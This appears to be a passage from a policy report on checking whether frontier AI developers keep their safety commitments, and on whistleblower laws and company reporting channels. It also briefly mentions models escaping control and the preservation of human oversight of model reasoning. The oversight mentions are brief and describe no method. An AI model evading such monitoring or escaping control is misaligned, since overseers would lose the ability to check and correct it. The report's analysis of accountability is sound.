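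When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, as public targets and not "hard commitments". Missing a goal therefore isn't a breach. But Anthropic has promised to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports, so concealing a missed goal would breach that promise.

Even a threshold that looks precise can be very hard to apply. Anthropic found its own capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. A leaked test score probably won't show whether a model has reached the threshold if Anthropic's own researchers can't tell.

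Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) partly avoided this problem by putting the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic had to make its case in an internal Capability Report, so a checker can look for the required evidence there without needing to know what the model can do. This still takes judgement, but an outside expert with the report could form a view.

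Promises with dates and numbers are the easiest to check, but they aren't always the most important. After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay probably didn't affect anyone's safety. A regulator who checks only easily tested promises may find out whether a company meets its deadlines but learn very little about its models.

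### Which version was in force

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. The same conduct can break one version and comply with the next, so the checker should first establish when the conduct occurred and then find the version that applied at that time.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force from 14 May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Under version 2.2, if the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to deploy a model after full testing, they had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, "before moving forward". The July 2026 version requires them to share their decisions promptly after they approve a Risk Report, and Anthropic no longer ties these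 reports to individual releases. In January 2026, a leaked email showing that the board received its papers two days after a release would have been strong evidence of a breach, but in August it would usually be evidence of very little. The exception is when Anthropic has relied heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are just as risky, because the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report.

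The rewrite changed the promises about pausing more. Version 2.2 included the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this standard, Anthropic promised to pause training until the standard was in place. More generally, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

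Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. One is when it has, or will imminently have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. An insider needed training logs and security records to show a breach of the old promise, and now also needs evidence of what senior managers believed about competitors, which very few people will have.

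Anthropic argues publicly that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that it could not meet the requirements for the most capable models without help from governments and other companies. Those may be good reasons for changing the policy, but they don't excuse any breach before 24 February 2026. Training can take months, and a project that ran from January to April would fall under both versions, so the checker would have to judge each decision by the text in force when it was made.

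Small amendments can matter too. Version 2.2 differed from its predecessor mainly in a footnote, which said that the ASL-3 Security Standard did not have to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. It put ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time that same month. If someone had reported in June 2025 that such an employee could steal the weights, the report might have been accurate without showing that Anthropic had broken its commitment.

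The checker also needs the right document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company addresses California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan. A breach of the voluntary policy leads to a fine under SB 53 only if the same conduct also breaks the legal framework or makes a public statement false.

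The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers must update the California framework at least once a year. Because they have 30 days to publish a material change, the version on a developer's website may be out of date for a few weeks. An employee could show what the framework said during that time by supplying the dated internal version.

### Which employees would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different violations of an international AI agreement. If a developer makes false statements about a project it has declared, the researchers and engineers on the project could know about it, as could the officials who ordered or coordinated the deception. If it secretly uses a known computing cluster, the people who manage the cluster may also know. If it hides a data centre, the potential witnesses also include builders, maintenance and security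 staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments.

The number of witnesses therefore depends heavily on how much physical work a violation takes. For company promises, this means an undisclosed training run should have many witnesses and a skipped evaluation fewer. If executives told the board too late, the only witnesses may be the executives, the directors and whoever prepared the board papers.

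Baker and colleagues also counted the people developers credited for several models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The companies didn't define contributors in the same way, and these models are now old. The totals are also a poor guide to how many people would know of any particular breach. Probably most of the 287 knew roughly when GPT-4 finished training, but far fewer would have known what the CEO told the board about it.

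An employee may hold decisive information without realising it. An engineer who gave 50 researchers access to a model on 1 September knows an important date, but may never have read the safety framework. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of a developer's declarations that relate to their own work, so they can point out errors. Journalists and regulators can similarly ask narrow factual questions. "When did your team first use this model?" will usually get a more reliable answer than "Did the company break its policy?", because the second requires the employee to interpret a policy that even its authors have had trouble applying.

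### Whether the record exists

A missing record is much stronger evidence of a breach if someone had a duty to create it. Version 2.2 required a Capability Report before Anthropic could conclude that a fully tested model was below the thresholds. If an employee with full access to the files found no such report for a model released in late 2025, that would be strong evidence of a breach. Missing minutes from a conversation between two managers would mean almost nothing, because nobody had promised to keep them.

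State laws mostly require developers to write documents for publication or for the authorities, and the retention rules cover those documents. SB 53, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes it, requires developers to keep for five years the passages they remove from their public reports. The rule doesn't clearly cover the raw test logs behind those passages, and it would be hard to argue that it covers messages about whether to run a test at all.

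In Illinois, developers will have to keep the unredacted report of their annual audit while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. According to METR, the state's attorney general may request access to the report. But the duty to keep the report may not extend to everything the auditor read. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

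New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar rule. According to the National Law Review, developers had to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, so anyone relying on that period should check it against the amended text.

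Messages are the records most likely to be lost. Many workplace chat systems can delete messages automatically after a set time, and some apps do so within hours. This can destroy the only evidence of what a manager knew, even if nobody intends a cover-up. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant messages, but the duty may begin long after the decision in question. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum period for keeping staff messages. An informant's dated note of a conversation can help if the original messages are gone, though it's weaker evidence because the informant wrote it.

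Legal privilege creates a different problem, since the record exists but the company may refuse to hand it over. In US law, privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email isn't enough to make it privileged. If a developer's lawyers wrote a memo on whether a late evaluation broke the framework, a regulator may never see it, but can still demand the evaluation log and the deployment date and use them to check whether the evaluation was late. Splitting a promise into small factual claims also helps here, because few of them depend on what the lawyers wrote.

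### Who can open it

Sensitive information, such as a model's weights or the details of its training, is harder to steal when fewer people have access to it, so developers have good reasons to keep it within small teams. But the same restrictions mean fewer people could notice a broken promise, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is protecting its secrets or limiting the number of witnesses.

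Anthropic tightened access to its Risk Reports in July 2026. It had promised to share the unredacted versions with all staff who had regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grows. But a checker would most want staff to see the information that is material to the risk assessment.

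Two hundred people is still a lot of potential witnesses. Anthropic presents these readers as a safeguard because they could object if the public version left out something important. They are useful witnesses to what a finished report contained, but the promise doesn't give them the raw test results or messages behind the report, so they might not notice if someone had left a bad result out of it.

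Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 go further. They describe several clearance levels and role-based permissions that control who can see sensitive material such as training techniques. Anthropic also planned to give employees only temporary access to model weights, after they gave a justification and a colleague approved. The plans were non-binding, but if Anthropic carried them out, fewer people would be able to describe what happened and there would be better logs of who did what.

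Anthropic also aims to build central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders". These records would be very useful to an investigator with legal powers, but the same system might flag an employee who was quietly copying documents for a regulator.

Each developer sets its own access rules, so Anthropic's are weak evidence of other developers' rules. At any developer, an investigator should ask which records an informant could open before drawing conclusions from what the informant didn't find. An engineer who searched for an approval and found none may have discovered a breach, or may have lacked permission to see the folder it was in.

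## What the law lets an AI employee disclose, and to whom

An employee who finds that a developer broke a safety commitment may be protected from dismissal for telling the attorney general but not for telling a journalist. In the United States, a private employer can usually dismiss a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Whistleblower statutes are exceptions, and each limits who is protected, what they may report and who they may tell.

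### California's general law

Most people who work on frontier models in the United States are in California, so the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, matters most. It protects employees in every industry who report a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024).

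To be protected, employees need reasonable cause to believe their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but they don't have to be right. They have the same protection if reporting such problems is part of their job. An employer also may not punish them for refusing to take part in something unlawful.

An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to how the employer treated them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can get damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

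Section 1102.5 doesn't protect contractors, but it does protect an employee whose relative made the report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises California's newer AI law for leaving out family members, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. However, the more general section 1102.5 already protects a spouse who works for the same company.

The biggest gap is that a dangerous act may not break any law. Before SB 53 passed, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* used the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. A tester who warned the government would have had no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke a law or regulation.

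### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, closes part of this gap. It lets a "covered employee" report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate it.

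A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could mean a substantial share of a developer's staff or only a few specialists on its safety team. Critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that cause loss of property, so a security engineer has a good claim to be covered, but a product engineer who happens to see a frightening test result may not be. Contractors are not covered, and the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

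The danger also has to reach the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It counts only if the model would give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Expert help with conventional explosives would not count.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use this channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who makes an honest but poorly founded report may therefore have no claim if the company identifies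 and punishes them. SB 53 doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify them, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

A covered employee who sues can ask a judge to halt the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for setting no time limit for suing and not providing for compensatory or punitive damages. These omissions are less serious because the act's remedies add to those available under other state laws. But the legislature left the $10,000 penalty for retaliation unchanged, while a developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million.

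### Does breaking a safety framework break the law?

Section 1102.5 protects reports of any suspected violation of a state statute. SB 53 is a state statute, and it requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. If the framework promises an outside evaluation before release and the company skips it, the company has violated SB 53. Section 1102.5 should therefore protect any employee who reports the violation with reasonable cause to believe it happened, whatever their job.

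SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the act under section 1102.5. That provision counters an objection a company might raise, that the legislature defined covered employees to limit who could report. The Institute for Law & AI also concludes that all employees can report a breach of a framework, and a court would probably agree.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's fine print leaves out many job roles and circumstances. That criticism is fair for the rules on reporting dangers, but much less so for reports that a company broke its own safety framework. Since the start of 2026, an employee who tells the attorney general that a company skipped a promised test is reporting a suspected violation of law, whereas before it was often only a broken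 promise.

This works only for developers that are large enough. In January 2026 the Institute thought that OpenAI was the only publicly known company that met both the computing power and revenue thresholds, though that count is probably out of date. A smaller frontier developer has no legal duty to follow a framework, but it is barred from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so its employees could report that it had lied about a test.

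The promise must also be in the framework the company published under SB 53, not just in a separate voluntary policy. It must be specific enough for an employee to have reasonable cause to believe the company broke it.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that protecting reports of danger only when a company has violated its own policies would lead companies to avoid adopting strong ones. SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to write vague frameworks. An employee who isn't covered can safely report a skipped test if the company promised the test in its framework, but perhaps not if it made no such promise.

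SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could also override the duty to comply with a framework. A breach would then be only a broken promise again, rather than a violation of the statute, and the argument would no longer hold.

### Trade secrets

Most useful records of a safety test probably contain something the developer would call a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Employees who wrongfully disclose trade secrets can be sued or even prosecuted.

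Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 bars retaliation against a covered employee who warns California's attorney general about such a danger, but the company might still be able to sue over trade secrets in the warning. If the employee also has grounds to suspect that the company breached its safety framework, the immunity should apply to a report of that breach.

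Immunity from a lawsuit doesn't protect an employee from being fired, however. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could claim that it fired an engineer for revealing its secret test methods, not for making the report. The engineer could argue that a disclosure permitted by federal law doesn't violate confidentiality, but relying on a court to accept this would be risky. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exclusion.

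An employee who isn't covered may therefore be safer telling the authorities which test the company skipped, and who has the log, than handing over the log. Regulators shouldn't dismiss a report for lacking documents. The employee may have left them out on a lawyer's advice, and the regulator may be able to demand them from the company.

### The federal bill

No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, but laws for particular industries protect some of them. The National Law Review points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of publicly traded companies and certain subsidiaries who report fraud or breaches of securities rules. The act might help an employee who believes a publicly traded company misled investors about safety, but it wouldn't ordinarily cover a report of a skipped safety test.

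U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, making three from each party, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and there is a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reported any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
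- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

They could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress.

The federal bill's threshold for danger is far lower than SB 53's. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that staff believe anyone could get around, then publicly misrepresents the test results. This damage is far below SB 53's threshold, but the federal bill would probably protect an employee who reported the danger.

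Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. If they won, they would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation for other losses. Employers could not make staff waive these rights by contract. The bill allows years to bring a lawsuit, but its complaint procedure comes from a law for airline workers, who have only 90 days to complain to the department. It would therefore be safer to complain within 90 days.

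Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the federal AI whistleblower bill was still pending, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the next Congress. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change may not hurt its chances much.

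For safety commitments, the bill's main weakness is that the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. An employee who reported a breach of an SB 53 framework would have no federal protection unless the breach also involved a security lapse or a substantial danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to cover violations of state AI laws too. They also want to remove its wording on a failure to respond appropriately, because employees would otherwise have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and almost any response might give the company a defence.

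Another proposed amendment would protect the staff of outside evaluators. They may see a developer hide a bad test result, but the bill probably wouldn't cover them because they work for a different organisation. Other amendments address ways an AI company can hurt employees without cutting their salary. One would make clear that lost pay includes equity, which makes up roughly half of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported data. Another would make it retaliation for an employer to withdraw a worker's visa sponsorship because they made a report.

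Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that proving a dismissal was retaliation is almost impossible. The proposed amendments would help by presuming retaliation if the employer acted against the employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise.

A separate proposal might give federal whistleblowers more to report. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill, drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. If Congress made these compulsory and also passed S. 1792, an employee could safely report that a developer had evaded an audit. Without S. 1792 or a similar law, the new requirements would not by themselves protect an employee who reported a breach.

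### New York and Illinois

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). They can file confidential complaints through a secure website. James can already act under New York's data security law and the federal law on computer hacking, Mondaq explains, and from 1 January 2027 she will be able to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November she created a special unit to lead this work. The unit will also provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). That expertise should help her office understand AI researchers' reports.

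The website doesn't itself protect anyone's job. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described a ban on retaliation in the 2025 proposal, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. But the final act is an amended version, so the proposal's wording isn't a reliable guide to the law.

New York's general whistleblower law is a safer basis for disclosure. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of dangers as well as violations of law, without requiring that 50 people be at risk. An employee usually has to try to raise the matter with the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent danger and cases where the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

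An employee in California can also use James's website, but their legal protection depends on what they report. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report lawbreaking to any government agency. SB 53's protection for reports of danger names only California's attorney general and federal authorities, so it probably doesn't cover a warning sent to New York.

Even before SB 315 takes effect, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It also covers violations of law, so employees should be able to report breaches of SB 315's framework duty once that duty begins in 2028.

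### Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through their work, and also colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that its reason was justified and unconnected with the report. A report that meets the directive's conditions is also lawful under EU trade-secret rules.

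People can report to national authorities or directly to the European AI Office. In November 2025, the Office opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI.

Like section 1102.5, the directive covers breaches of law, not dangers in general. Breaking the voluntary Code of Practice isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, so the employee needs reasonable grounds to think the developer has also failed in its duties under the act.

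Staff in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but they probably can't rely on European employment law if their employer fires them for it. Section 1102.5 may not help either, because it protects reports of violations of federal, state and local law. An American employee who finds a breach of both SB 53 and the AI Act would be better off reporting the SB 53 breach to California first.

### Going to the press

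None of the American laws described here protects an employee of a private AI company for giving information directly to a journalist. The federal bill wouldn't change this. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply either, because the disclosure isn't made in confidence to an official or an attorney. An employee who reports to a regulator and then leaks the same file to a newspaper is still protected for the report, but the leak gives the company a separate reason to dismiss them.

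Journalists have much stronger legal protection than their sources. The US Constitution generally lets them publish true information on matters of public concern even if the source obtained it illegally, provided that they took no part in the illegal act, but it doesn't stop a private company from firing the source. This is one reason leaks from AI developers are often anonymous, and anonymity alone doesn't imply that a source has something to hide.

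The EU directive protects public disclosure in some cases. Generally, someone must first report the breach to the authorities and receive no appropriate response in time. They can go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include similar exceptions, but not for classified information. They argue that without these exceptions, employees have to choose between using official channels that may have failed them and losing all protection.

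The table compares the main laws. All of them also protect at least some reports made inside the company.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Recipients outside the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Any government or law enforcement agency | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities | Court order against retaliation, legal fees, remedies under other state laws |
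| Federal bill, S. 1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, mishandled dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
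| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Government and law enforcement agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | National authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Set by national law |

### Objections to stronger protection

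The most serious objection to protecting every disclosure about frontier models is that it could expose secrets. A company could hire a rival's engineer and claim that stolen model weights were part of a whistleblower report. A public warning about a dangerous ability might also help someone reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI takes both risks seriously, and the usual answer is to protect only reports made inside the company or to government. This works well against theft by competitors, because an attorney general doesn't compete with AI developers. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing the reports.

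The objection is stronger against protecting disclosures to the press, because nobody can take a secret back once a newspaper has printed it. Gitau and colleagues would make public disclosure a last resort, but an employee would still have to judge whether the danger was imminent, and could be wrong. Protecting employees only when they reveal that a danger exists, and not when they release model weights or technical instructions, would remove much of this risk.

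Employers also worry about unfounded claims. Mondaq warns companies that James's appeal may lead people to report concerns to her "whether well-founded or not". The laws partly address this by requiring reasonable cause, reasonable belief or good faith. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. That will reassure employers, but it could discourage some of the people the bill is supposed to help, because serious AI risks are often uncertain until something goes wrong.

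An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report to make dismissal harder, and the proposed 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. But the employer could still rebut the presumption with records of the poor work, especially those made before the report. SB 53 also states that a temporary court order doesn't prevent a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

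Whistleblower protections probably place little burden on employers. Bullock and Arnold point out that the federal bill wouldn't delay a product or dictate any safety practice, since companies would only have to refrain from retaliating. SB 53 requires somewhat more, including notices to staff and the internal reporting channel, but a company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford these. Even Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, whom Bullock and Arnold describe as libertarian-minded and focused on innovation, reacted favourably to bills of this kind.

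Gitau and colleagues propose amendments that would penalize companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe as much as $50 million per violation, whereas it can easily ignore California's $10,000 penalty.

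## Company reporting channels, secrecy agreements and dismissals

An employee who wins a retaliation case may do so years after losing the job, so most people deciding whether to speak will probably think more about what the company could do to them right away. It could threaten to sue over a secrecy agreement, withhold shares that make up much of their pay, or dismiss them for a reason that no outsider can check. The company also runs the office where they would normally report a problem first.

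### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", meaning AI that can match people at most work. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali and colleagues report that he refused, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned.

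In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox. Departing staff who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have stopped Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, from revealing how OpenAI's models worked, but this one would also have stopped him from calling the company reckless, even if he relied only on public information.

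Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported on leaked company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some of them signed by Altman. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

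Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. If everyone had signed the agreement and obeyed it, reporters would have had a much harder time learning about it, because nobody could have told them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 it promised not to enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

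Companies can also use equity as a threat without cancelling it. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff often depend on sales the company organises. A former employee who keeps every share may still worry about being left out of the next sale.

OpenAI's agreements also led to an anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that insiders were concerned because the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports.

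An SEC rule prohibits imposing an agreement that silences whistleblowers, even if no one keeps quiet because of it. The complainants therefore needed only the text of the agreements as evidence, which any employee who had signed one could supply. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one of them ended in an $18 million penalty.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

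On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". This was the same open letter that complained of companies' weak duties to disclose risks. As The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported, the signatories wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns both internally and with the public. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

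- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to withhold vested equity as punishment for it;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

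OpenAI had already given the signatories much of what they wanted on criticism when it dropped its exit terms. Companies would find it much harder to let employees publish confidential information, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories argued that employees needed this option because ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover many of the risks that worried the signatories.

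### Who receives a report inside the company

OpenAI already required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation when five US senators wrote to the company in July 2024. The senators asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself and to whom its own channels reported (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). The second question matters because a hotline does not protect employees if their reports go to the manager who caused the problem.

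When lawyers investigated the events around Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, employees reportedly had no confidential way to give them information. The board announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when the investigation ended in March 2024. In October 2024, a few months after the row over secrecy agreements, the company published its whistleblowing policy.

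Transformer describes OpenAI's reporting policy as quite general, with little detail about how the company protects people who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued or a regulator investigated. Lawyers can help because they know what the law requires and can tell staff to preserve documents, but they represent the company and may be able to claim legal privilege over what they write about a report.

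Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches of the policy. This officer also approved model releases, so an employee might have to report a bad decision to one of the people who made it. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by promising a way to escalate reports about the officer's conduct to board members.

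In late 2025 Anthropic became the second major developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI workers, wants companies to also publish how often staff use their reporting channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not committed to this when Anthropic was preparing its policy. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company's hotline solves problems early or whether employees are too afraid to use it.

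Less is public about the other large developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, could not assess the whistleblowing policies of Google DeepMind and xAI in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* because neither had published one. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. The companies claim to have internal channels and to forbid retaliation, and some of these channels may work well. One developer, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness about these channels.

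After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book critical of the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. Her book wasn't about AI safety, and Meta might treat a researcher's warning about a dangerous model differently, but a researcher there would still be wise to read their contract before issuing one.

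SB 53's rules on internal channels should have narrowed the differences between companies. However, they don't require companies to let employees appeal internally if managers reject their report, or to publish the outcomes.

A good policy also does little for employees who haven't read it or don't believe it. The AI company staff AIWI interviewed often didn't know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected quiet harm to their career rather than dismissal. AIWI probably hears most from people who are already worried, so these interviews are weak evidence of how common such fears are.

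### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, on 1 October 2026 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led the work on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its co-authors included Wang and two of OpenAI's most senior scientists, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki.

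That ability was in doubt by the summer of 2026, when some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni helped write a similar proposal at OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

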